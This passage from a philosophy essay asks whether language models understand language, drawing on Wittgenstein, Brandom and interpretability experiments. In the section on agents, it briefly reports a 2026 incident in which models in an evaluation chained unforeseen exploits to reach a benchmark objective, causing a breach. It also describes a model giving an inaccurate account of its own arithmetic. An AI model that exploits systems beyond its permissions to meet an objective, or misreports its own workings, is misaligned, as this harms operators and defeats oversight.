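A more serious objection comes from *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, which argues that later training makes a model's states about what people *believe*, rather than about the world. If every rater thought that Napoleon was unusually short, training would reward the model for agreeing, and the states that produced its answer would have done what they were selected to do. A pupil also gets marks for saying what her teacher believes, and we don't conclude that her essay is about her teacher's beliefs. But she also learns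 about the world in other ways, which a model that only ever learned from raters would not. The objection is weaker when the model's success depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a program runs or a robot lifts a cup.

Others think no training history could ground a model's words. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) regards grounding as something organisms achieve by encountering a world they care about. A reader of the post by Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as the one that holds an oven's temperature, until they guide successful behaviour. Another added that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree about the thermometer, and about a neuron that detects edges without knowing what an edge is, because they don't claim that models understand anything.

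They also warn that a model's states may track features we have no words for. The state that leads a model to call someone "honest" might track something that only roughly matches honesty. Everyone who read the word would still take it to mean *honest*, and if meaning can be borrowed, they would be reading it correctly.

### What the words inherit and what the model can do

The words in the pharmacy's recording refer to blood thinners, though the recording understands nothing. If a model's words refer to these drugs because doctors and pharmacologists have used those words to refer to them, this is no more evidence that the model understands the words than that the recording does.

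But the model can do more than the recording, because it changes its advice when the patient says that she is still bleeding. The history of the model's words explains why its reply is about her tablets, but not how the model recognised that she needed help.

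## Whether a language model takes part in the practice of language

A model that asks a bleeding patient the right questions uses those words as a doctor does. If understanding is an ability to use words correctly, the model may seem to understand them too.

### "What counts is use!"

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, defends the claim in the title. Some linguists had complained that ChatGPT lacked the principles of linguistic structure because it could not draw a correct tree diagram of "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". Lupyan replies that a five-year-old can't draw one either and is still a highly competent speaker. "What counts is use!" Lupyan writes. People use language to do things, such as working out what others have in mind or persuading them to act in the speaker's interests.

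Lupyan is mainly arguing with linguists about grammar. But one can extend the argument to understanding with Wittgenstein's help.

1. No private image or feeling could settle whether a speaker understands a word.
2. So what she says settles it.
3. Language models say the right things.
4. So they understand.

The first step has good support from Wittgenstein's examples, such as the man who keeps crying "Now I have it!" but can never carry on. The second is the weakest, because much of what is public is not part of what a speaker says. The wedding guest recites her Hungarian toast perfectly, but how she learned it and what she can't do next show that she doesn't understand it. The builder's assistant shows his understanding by fetching slabs. So someone can agree that there is no private test and still want to look at more than the text. The beetle in the box, which defenders of the models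 sometimes appeal to here, doesn't show that everything except a speaker's words is private.

Lupyan ends with a short story by Terry Bisson in which bears discover fire and keep one going all winter. We could insist that it isn't real fire, or we could reconsider what bears can do. It's easy to tell that the fire is real, because fire burns the same way whoever lit it, but whether "I'll be there at six" is a promise or a line in a play depends on who is speaking and what people may expect at six.

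### A record of other people's lives

Alexander Stern, in an April 2026 article in Commonweal, uses the same texts against the models. He argues that a child learns words while eating, playing and getting to know people, and that adult speech remains just as closely tied to what we do. If you hand me a red pen and I say, "No, I meant the blue one on the bookshelf," I am getting us back to our task, not reporting what my brain was doing a moment ago. Wittgenstein wrote that an expression has meaning "only in the stream of life". On this view, a model continues the record that people left of their tasks but has never had such tasks itself.

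This is a good reason to think use involves more than text, but it doesn't show how much of human life a speaker has to share. Stern thinks that models would have to be capable of being born, and that they now take part in a conversation no more than a calculator does, "not at all". But Stern also quotes Wittgenstein's example of a dog, which can believe its master is at the door but apparently not that he will come the day after tomorrow. The dog shares part of our life, so sharing it need not be all or nothing. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, also starts from Wittgenstein and concludes that models don't understand language "but they *do* it".

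Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, explains how a record of use could enable a model to do so much. Co-text is the text around a word. Context also includes the situation, the people involved, their purposes and what they already know. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm. If the speaker rolls her eyes, that is part of the context but not the co-text. Durt holds that language models have only co-text.

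Durt quotes Christopher Manning, who argued that models learn meanings from connections among words, as people do. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns something about the word when told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt replies that this works for people because they already understand some of the other words, and because the world meant something to them before they had any words. A child can learn "cat" from a single example because she already knows the furry animal.

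Durt nevertheless rejects the idea that models merely parrot us. What people write depends on their circumstances, so patterns in their writing can make up for a good deal of missing context, and Durt thinks we should ask how much. They may make up for a lot in the patient's case, since people who write about bleeding after an extraction also write about what to ask and what to do.

A less convincing claim is that sensors and motors would give a model only "more co-text", because whether the data were real or synthetic would make no difference to the model. It would make no difference to a brain in a vat either, and everything we see reaches our own brains as nerve signals. If this argument showed that models have no access to context, it would show that we have none. Durt can answer that our signals belong to a life that already matters to us, but then the important difference is that life,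 not the form in which the data arrive.

### The parrot that says "That's red"

Robert Brandom's theory gives a more exact account of what taking part would involve. In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, he imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but reliability isn't enough to make its response a report. Iron also responds reliably to its surroundings, by rusting in some of them, and nobody thinks it is reporting anything.

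Brandom argues that the parrot doesn't treat "red" as following from "scarlet", ruling out "green" or implying "coloured", and that it doesn't commit itself to anything. When a passenger tells a driver that the light is red, he may rely on this and brake, and he may also ask how she knows. If the light was green, she has to take it back. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and of whether they are entitled to them, which Brandom compares to keeping score in a game. According to Brandom (2018), understanding what someone has said means knowing what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it.

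An example from Wilfrid Sellars shows what commitment adds. John works in a tie shop and discovers that the new electric lights make him mistake blue ties for green ones, so he learns to say "It looks green" instead of "It's green". The tie still prompts him to say "green", but he withholds endorsement of the claim that it is green, which the parrot can't do because it never endorsed anything.

Unlike this parrot, current language models can draw inferences from color words. If you ask one whether a ball can be scarlet and green all over, it will say no and explain why. A model trained only on text can infer "red" from "scarlet", but it can't see a ball and call it "scarlet". Brandom says that on Sellars's view such inferences are "empty" without any connection to perception, just as the parrot's response is "blind" without inference. Models that take images can do both, so the dispute about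 them is mainly about commitment.

### "I'll remind you on Friday"

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her mother's prescription runs out at the weekend, and it writes, "I'll remind you on Friday morning." She asks how it can do that once she has closed the window. It answers that it has no way to contact her and should not have offered, and it suggests that she set an alarm on her phone.

The chatbot does much of what a person would do here. It treats "I'll remind you" as implying that it can reach her on Friday, and withdraws the offer because it can't. It also takes into account that she still needs a reminder. So it keeps track of what a promise commits a speaker to, at least within the conversation.

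We can test whether the chatbot was responding to her reason or just backing down. Suppose she raises the same doubt with a second chatbot that has access to her calendar and really can remind her. If this chatbot also apologises and withdraws the offer, it is only doing what people often do when challenged. If it shows her the entry it has made for Friday, it is responding to the facts about what it can do.

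But nothing in the conversation holds the first chatbot to its promise. If she had not challenged it, she would have received no reminder on Friday. A neighbour who forgot such a promise would owe her an apology, and she would trust him less next time. The chatbot loses nothing by failing to remind her, and may have no record of the promise when she next opens it. Access to a calendar makes the reminder more likely to arrive, but an alarm clock can also deliver a reminder without making a promise.

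Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, accepts that chatbots give reasons, answer challenges and retract claims, but argues that they only simulate assertion. Sambrotta also objects to the view that somebody else asserts things through the chatbot, as a client does through a spokesman, because usually nobody identifiable takes responsibility for what it says. This seems right about a general-purpose chatbot, but if a bank's chatbot promised a refund, the customer would expect the bank to pay.

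Models might also partly assert things, as small children do. Sambrotta rejects this too, because adults who correct a child treat her as having committed herself to what she said, whereas training only adjusts a model to the statistics of words. This contrast is too quick, because we can't tell from how a model was trained what it now responds to, and the second chatbot might pass the test with the calendar. Sambrotta's stronger point is that nobody holds the model answerable for what it says.

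Sambrotta is more sympathetic to the view that we are playing a game of make-believe, in which we treat a chatbot's words as if someone had asserted them. Mallory proposed this view in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* to explain how we can learn from chatbots even if their words mean nothing. It may describe a user who knows what she is doing, but the woman who relies on a reminder isn't pretending. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes a similar danger with claims that are stronger than the evidence for them. Readers draw further conclusions from such claims, and whoever made the claims never has to answer for the results.

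A speaker may not have to be answerable for what he says in order to understand it. Imagine a man with severe memory loss who promises to phone his sister on Friday. He will forget by lunchtime, and she knows not to rely on him or blame him. But he understands what he said, and he might even ask her for a pen to write it down. A follower of Brandom can fairly reply that the man learned to promise when people could still hold him to it. But this reply implies that a speaker can understand a promise that nobody can now hold him to.

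### Asymmetric communication

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) combines Brandom's and Wittgenstein's ideas with sociological theories in which communication is complete only when the receiver interprets it. Fenoglio argues that people and models do communicate, but that the two sides differ in three ways.

- Only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness.
- Only people are accountable for what is said and done.
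- A model's output counts for something only if people take it up.

Fenoglio says these conditions hold however capable the model is. If it invents a court case, we can call the output wrong, but the model has not made a mistake, because it never committed itself to anything. Making a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge and sanction you. Behaviour alone can't show that a model occupies this position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it that position.

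The third condition doesn't clearly distinguish models from people, since a person's letter has no effect on anyone either if nobody opens it. The first condition also needs care, because the receiver can be wrong. For example, a learner of Portuguese may reject a chatbot's correction that is in fact right.

The second condition matters most, and it is broadly true of models today. But people can understand a practice without having official standing in it. Before the Civil War, the law in the American South did not let enslaved people make binding contracts, yet they understood what it was to give one's word. Fenoglio could reply that they held one another to their promises even though the courts would not. That is true, but they could do so because they remembered what they had promised, cared about it and could act on it. If these facts about the speakers themselves are what matters, then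 evidence about a model's memory, aims and behaviour is relevant after all.

### Agents that act and fail

Many models now act as well as talk. Suppose the owner of a shared folder tells an agent to delete the old drafts, and the agent deletes them. The owner then writes, "Not the March one," and the agent restores that file. "The March one" works much as "slab" did for the builder's assistant. It directs the agent to a particular file, and the owner can see whether the agent picked the right one.

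This weakens the objection that a model only continues a record of what other people did. It also counts against the philosopher Alva Noë's remark, quoted by Stern, that computers "don't actually do anything". *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) goes further and describes agents that started without language and developed their own signs while learning a shared task. It argues that the reward for succeeding at the task creates a difference between correct and incorrect uses of a sign. Fenoglio says that conventions arising among models are only stable patterns, and become norms only if people treat them as norms. But if a sign sends another agent to the wrong place, the task fails whether or not a person is watching.

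Fenoglio also denies that messages between machines count as communication if no human reads or acts on them. But suppose one agent sends another a message that a file is locked, and the second waits before editing the file. It would be odd to say that the message communicated nothing until a person read the log.

Fenoglio is right, though, that agents don't become responsible by doing something nobody planned. One example is a security incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During an evaluation, models reached a narrow benchmark objective by chaining together exploits that nobody had foreseen. People had set the objective and the permissions, and people had to answer for the breach. Fenoglio therefore calls what agents do "delegated human agency". But someone can act for another person and still understand the instructions. If a child breaks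 a window, her parents may have to pay for it, but that doesn't show that she misunderstood "Don't kick the ball near the house".

The objection about needing also still stands, because the builder's assistant may want the house finished before winter, while the agent has no use for the folder. How much this matters probably depends on the word. A clerk can delete the right draft without caring about any of the drafts, so it is hard to see why an agent would need to care to understand "delete". "Hope" is different. Wittgenstein thought only those who had mastered a language could hope, and that hoping belonged to a complicated form of life. Stern reports that ChatGPT wrote, "Maybe I don't feel hope. But I can practice it", but it can't practise hope if nothing matters to it.

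### In the game without playing it

The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a position between these two sides. He doesn't think current models have beliefs, intentions or a stable view of the world, according to *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*, a post that quotes him. But he compares their outputs to rumours. A rumour can come from a whole community without any one person meaning it, and we can still understand it, question it and trace where it came from. He also points out that people gossip and talk lazily, so not all human speech meets the standard critics apply to models.

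In *Computation and its Connotations*, Wolfendale says that Brandom's parrot gives us "options for moves". If the parrot is reliable, we can assert that the thing is red, though the parrot has asserted nothing. He thinks models differ from the parrot but have trouble separating what a word *implies* from what it merely brings to mind. "That's strange" and "That's queer" often support the same conclusions, but they lead a conversation in different directions. A model learns both kinds of connection together. Wolfendale suggests that working through intermediate steps and training on checkable answers may help "reasoning" models separate them.

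This position fits the chatbot's promise better than either extreme. The chatbot made an offer, identified what was wrong with it and gave a reason for withdrawing it. A rumour can't do that. Wolfendale thinks people differ from current models because others can change their views by asking for their reasons. The woman did change what the chatbot wrote next, but unless something preserves the correction after that conversation, the next person who mentions a prescription may get the same offer.

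## What experiments on language models show about understanding

The woman who asked about her mother's prescription could judge the chatbot only by what it wrote. Researchers can ask the same model thousands of questions, and they can also read and change its internal activity more freely than anyone can with a person.

A model that has only stored answers should fail on cases unlike the stored ones, so success on new cases is evidence that it has learned something more general. People who understand a word also tend to apply it in the way they explain it, and researchers can check whether models do the same. Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. If the model answers by keeping track of what a sentence is about, some internal state must carry that information, and changing that state should change the answer. Results like these matter to anyone who thinks understanding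 is an ability or depends on the right internal states, but they will not persuade someone who thinks understanding is an experience.

### Singular and plural

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, looked for such a state in BERT, an early language model that learns by filling gaps in sentences. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go", although the plural "keys" is nearer to the gap.

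Each of BERT's 12 layers turns every word into a list of 768 numbers, r. Researchers can train a small separate program, a probe, to work out from r whether the word is singular:

P(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

Here θ is a list of weights that the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well, r contains the information, but BERT may not use it.

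So Lasri and colleagues took the information out. The weights θ pick out a direction in the space of possible lists, and one can subtract the part of r that lies along it:

r′ = r − (θ · r / |θ|²) θ

With lists of only two numbers, if r = (3, 4) and θ = (1, 0), then r′ = (0, 4), which removes the 3 that the probe relied on. The researchers then trained a new probe on what was left and removed its direction too, repeating this until no probe of this kind could tell singular from plural. BERT then did worse at choosing the verb. They found that BERT stores grammatical number separately for nouns and verbs, and passes it from nouns to verbs between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence.

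Damaging a network almost anywhere may make it worse at something, so experiments like this need a control. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) repeats its interventions with arbitrary words in place of the correct forms, because the effect of an intervention on grammar should not extend to arbitrary words. Researchers can also add information instead of removing it. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), adding or removing a single feature associated with a noun's number changed which verb forms a small model preferred.

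This is good evidence that a model has an internal state and uses it, though only for a very small part of language. BERT could track every plural in English without representing what a key is used for.

### Defining a haiku and writing one

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models apply concepts as they define them. They first asked why a short exam can show that a person understands something. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one good question will expose the mistake. There are endless ways to misunderstand "haiku", but people make only a few of these mistakes. For the same reason, an arithmetic teacher doesn't check whether her pupils mean quus by "plus".

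They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as correct (1) or incorrect (0), and write f* for the right interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if the following holds for every interpretation f that a person might have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model might interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It could then answer everything in S correctly and still have the concept wrong. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

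As their keystone they used definitions. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as "slant rhyme", "strict dominance" and "sunk cost fallacy". The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example of their own under certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The table shows how often they went wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing would give 50% in the first column. (The published rates for that column are twice as high, because Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled them so that guessing scores 1.)

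| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when producing | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified them as not rhyming. To measure how often such conflicts occurred, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which of the two it was. GPT-4o's responses conflicted 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for two "reasoning" models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

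In a further test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but rejected this answer when grading it. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues regard that figure as a minimum, since a model may also approve of its own mistakes.

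The study gives strong reason not to treat a good definition as proof of understanding. It is less clear that the failures are as inhuman as the name suggests. The study gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but does not measure how often people who can define "Nash equilibrium" fail to find one. Many students can recite that definition but can't apply it. The reverse also happens, as with Lupyan's five-year-old, who speaks well but can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

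Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address this worry by making the keystones harder, so that a model also had to classify several examples correctly. This helped only a little. But they then required ten more correct answers before counting a concept as understood, and someone who is right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

Some of the tasks also require more than a grasp of the concept. A woman deaf from birth might define rhyme perfectly and still misjudge whether "cough" rhymes with "bough". A language model may be in a similar position, because it processes tokens rather than sounds. Not having access to sound doesn't explain the mistakes in game theory, however.

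All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates may not hold for the models of late 2026. The difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini suggests that self-contradiction, at least, is not a permanent feature of language models. DeepSeek-R1 shows, though, that a model can be consistent and still be wrong, since it misapplied concepts about as often as the others.

### Apples and institutions

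A model may also apply a concept correctly until someone changes the wording. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe research on arguments like these:

- All apples are edible fruits, and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits.
- All apples are vegetations, and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions.

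Both arguments are valid, provided there are apples, but a model was less likely to accept the argument about institutions. The examples don't match exactly, because one concludes "all" and the other only "some". But when researchers examined the model's internal workings, they found a mechanism that handled the logical form correctly, and others that responded to whether the statements were plausible and outweighed it.

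Psychologists have long known that people make a similar mistake, accepting an argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion. So the model's mistake doesn't show that it has no grasp of validity. But linguistic competence is a stable ability, and a model that reasons poorly whenever the subject is strange has less of it than its successes on familiar arguments suggest.

### From Dallas to Austin

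In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The neurons of a language model are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore built a "replacement model", using the method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement model imitates much of the original using 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. In the replacement model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital"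 to make "Austin" more probable.

This was only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it on that model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that made it name a capital, it gave something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

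The Texas step could be replaced, so the model was not only completing a memorised sentence about Dallas. But it also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so it was using a shortcut as well as the two steps.

In another experiment, researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The features for smallness and for oppositeness were largely the same in all three, while separate features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a French synonym in French and a Chinese one in Chinese. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The synonym features needed six times their normal strength to have this effect, so these were not normal conditions. Even so, the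 experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model deals only in particular strings of characters, since "small" and its Chinese equivalent have no characters in common. It fits the view that a concept is a role in a network of other concepts, and that words from different languages can share that role. It doesn't show what, if anything, connects the network to small things in the world.

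The model added 36 and 59 by two routes. One estimated that the answer was near 92, and the other worked out that it ended in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its reply described adding the ones and carrying the 1. This is the reverse of the Potemkin study, in which models explained something well but did it badly. A cyclist can likewise balance well and give a mistaken account of how she does it. The result is another reason not to rely on a model's account of itself.

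These methods have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original. It also reuses the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and the method leaves those patterns unexplained. So the experiments show that a language model sometimes works through an intermediate step, but not how often.

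### A board the model never saw

The Texas step involves one fact, but a model that understood a changing situation would have to keep many facts up to date at once. The best-known test of this used a model trained only on records of Othello games. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap some of the opponent's discs between two of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

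According to Beckmann and Queloz, the model that Li and colleagues trained nearly always made legal moves, although it had never seen the board or the rules. It still did so when the researchers excluded from its training every game that began with a particular move, about a quarter of all possible games, so it could not have been replaying stored games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each of the 64 squares from the model's activity. Simple probes did badly, while more complicated ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. But a complicated probe might be computing the board state rather than reading it from the model's activity. Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes did very well if they were trained to label pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". This makes sense, because the model had to produce moves for each player in turn.

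The researchers changed the model's internal record of a disc from one colour to the other, and the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The model was therefore using the record to choose its moves, which answers a sceptic who says that it doesn't represent the board. Finding the record would not have been enough, because a scientist can also find jet streams in a climate simulation that has no variable for them, and nobody thinks the simulation knows about jet streams.

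This finding supports accounts on which understanding requires an internal model of the subject. But the board is tiny and the game's rules are strict, and towards the end of a game the model seemed to rely more on simpler rules of thumb and less on its record of the board. Its internal states would also fit any game with the same structure, such as turning cups up and down on a tray, so whether they are *about* discs on a board depends on one's theory of reference.

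### Learning the answers or learning the rule

In a simpler task, researchers could watch a network change from one way of working to another. Nanda and colleagues, whose experiment Beckmann and Queloz also describe, trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but with 113 numbers instead of 12. So 55 + 71 makes 13, because 126 is 113 more than 13. There are only 12,769 such sums (113 × 113), and a network can memorise the ones it is trained on.

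At first, the model got the sums in its training data right and most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this sudden improvement "grokking".

The network had found a method that nobody taught it. It treated each number as an angle and added the angles using formulas such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

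To add a and b, it in effect gave every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113) for five values of k

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 12 would score 0.998 for 55 + 71, almost as much as the right answer, 13. Larger values of k separate neighbouring answers better but give high scores to some numbers further away. Only the right answer scores highly for all five values of k.

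At different points in training, the researchers disabled the parts of the network that used this method and, separately, everything else. They found that the method had been developing while the network still relied on memory. Test results jumped only when the memorised answers faded. They faded because the training procedure penalised large weights, which favoured the method because it needed smaller ones.

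So training by prediction can produce a general rule as well as memorised answers. Millière and Buckner report a similar result for grammar. Models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb still made the verb agree with the subject when many words separated them.

Large models both memorize and reason. Merullo and colleagues, whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason and to answer questions about a passage it was given.

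### Tacit knowledge and grades of understanding

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) offers a way to describe what these models have learned. A computer program that looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database has explicit knowledge. A system whose answers merely fit a rule may not know the rule. The philosopher Martin Davies placed *tacit knowledge* between these two cases. A system has tacit knowledge if a single internal cause explains all the answers that belong together.

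Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and gives the same answer to many rewordings. If it has memorised each sentence separately, changing what it has stored for one will not affect the others, but if the answers have a common cause, changing that cause will change them all. Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it completed the sentence with "Berlin". The edited model then gave matching answers to reworded questions, and wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

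Davies himself doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. "Coffee" produces somewhat different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so nothing constant seemed to be available to trigger a common process. Budding replies that the two patterns only need to be similar enough for the network to treat them alike, and considers the evidence for such similarity convincing but preliminary. An example from Lindsey and colleagues also supports this reply. The feature that Claude used for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when it predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number, 36. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

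Tacit knowledge marks a principled difference between a language model and Block's table of conversations. The table's outputs would fit every rule of English, but those that fit the same rule would have no common cause, since the table stores each conversation separately. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any fuller sense. A speaker may know a rule of grammar tacitly and lack the concepts to state it, and many philosophers would require more than this for understanding.

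Beckmann and Queloz are willing to speak of understanding in language models. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three grades of it. *Conceptual* understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Their example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects things into facts and, at its best, keeps track of those facts as they change, as the Othello model did. *Principled* understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that explains them, as in the sums on a circle.

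These grades are more useful than a yes or no, but the highest one seems too easy to reach. A clock adds hours by turning through angles, so three hours after eleven it shows two, but it doesn't understand addition. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network learned the principle from examples, while a clockmaker built it into the clock. That difference explains why the network's success is impressive, but someone may still doubt that a device that does only this one thing understands it.

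They also stress that large models are a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that work in parallel with little central control. We usually trust a person who has answered many questions well, because we assume the same grasp of the subject produced all the answers. But a model may use a general rule for one answer and a shallow association for the next.

### The mathematics of 2026

Beckmann and Queloz doubted in 2025 that models were good at finding new principles after training. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and the model showed that it can grow faster than he thought. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI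 shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had settled another old question, the Jacobian conjecture, in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to move points. For example, one rule sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial rule undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can always undo the original. The counterexample meets this condition, but no polynomial rule can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to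 find it.

Nobody had known either answer, so neither was in the training data. Text that merely resembled a proof would not have been enough, since a single false step makes a proof fail. The models probably recombined published methods, as human mathematicians usually do, but they had to choose the right methods, adapt them and fit them together in a way that specialists had missed for decades. If a sceptic calls all of that "recombination", the word no longer contrasts with reasoning. These results therefore count heavily against the idea that language models only rearrange stored text, and against the more careful view that they can only fill gaps between familiar examples.

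These results don't show that a model's word "tea" refers to tea, because mathematical words are the ones whose role among other words comes closest to being enough to give them meaning. The results also leave open whether models experience anything. Mathematicians check each step of a proof, and a step is no less valid if whoever wrote it felt nothing. We also can't infer from a model's success with polynomials that it would judge a slant rhyme correctly, because the mechanisms inside a model can be very uneven.

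### Results and theories

The table matches the main results to the accounts of understanding they bear on. It leaves out the view that understanding is an experience, because none of these experiments supports or undermines it.

| Result | What it supports | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's verbs go wrong without information about number | Accounts that require internal states the model uses, for grammar only | The view that models attend only to neighbouring words |
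| Models define concepts correctly and misapply them | Ability accounts that test application as well as explanation | Inferring understanding from a good definition |
| Models reject valid arguments with odd subject matter | Accounts that require a stable ability | Inferring competence from success on familiar cases |
| Swapping Texas for California changes Austin to Sacramento | Accounts that require suitable internal representations | The view that models only complete memorised sentences |
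| English, French and Chinese share features for "small" | Conceptual role accounts | The view that models deal only in strings of letters |
| Changing the internal Othello board changes the moves | Accounts that require an internal model of the subject | The view that prediction can't produce such a model |
| A network replaces memorised sums with a general method | Ability accounts that require success on new cases | The view that training by prediction yields only memorised answers |
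| Moving the Eiffel Tower to Berlin changes many answers together | Tacit knowledge | The comparison with Block's table |
| Models settle open problems in mathematics | Ability accounts, and conceptual role accounts of mathematical words | The view that models only recombine stored text |
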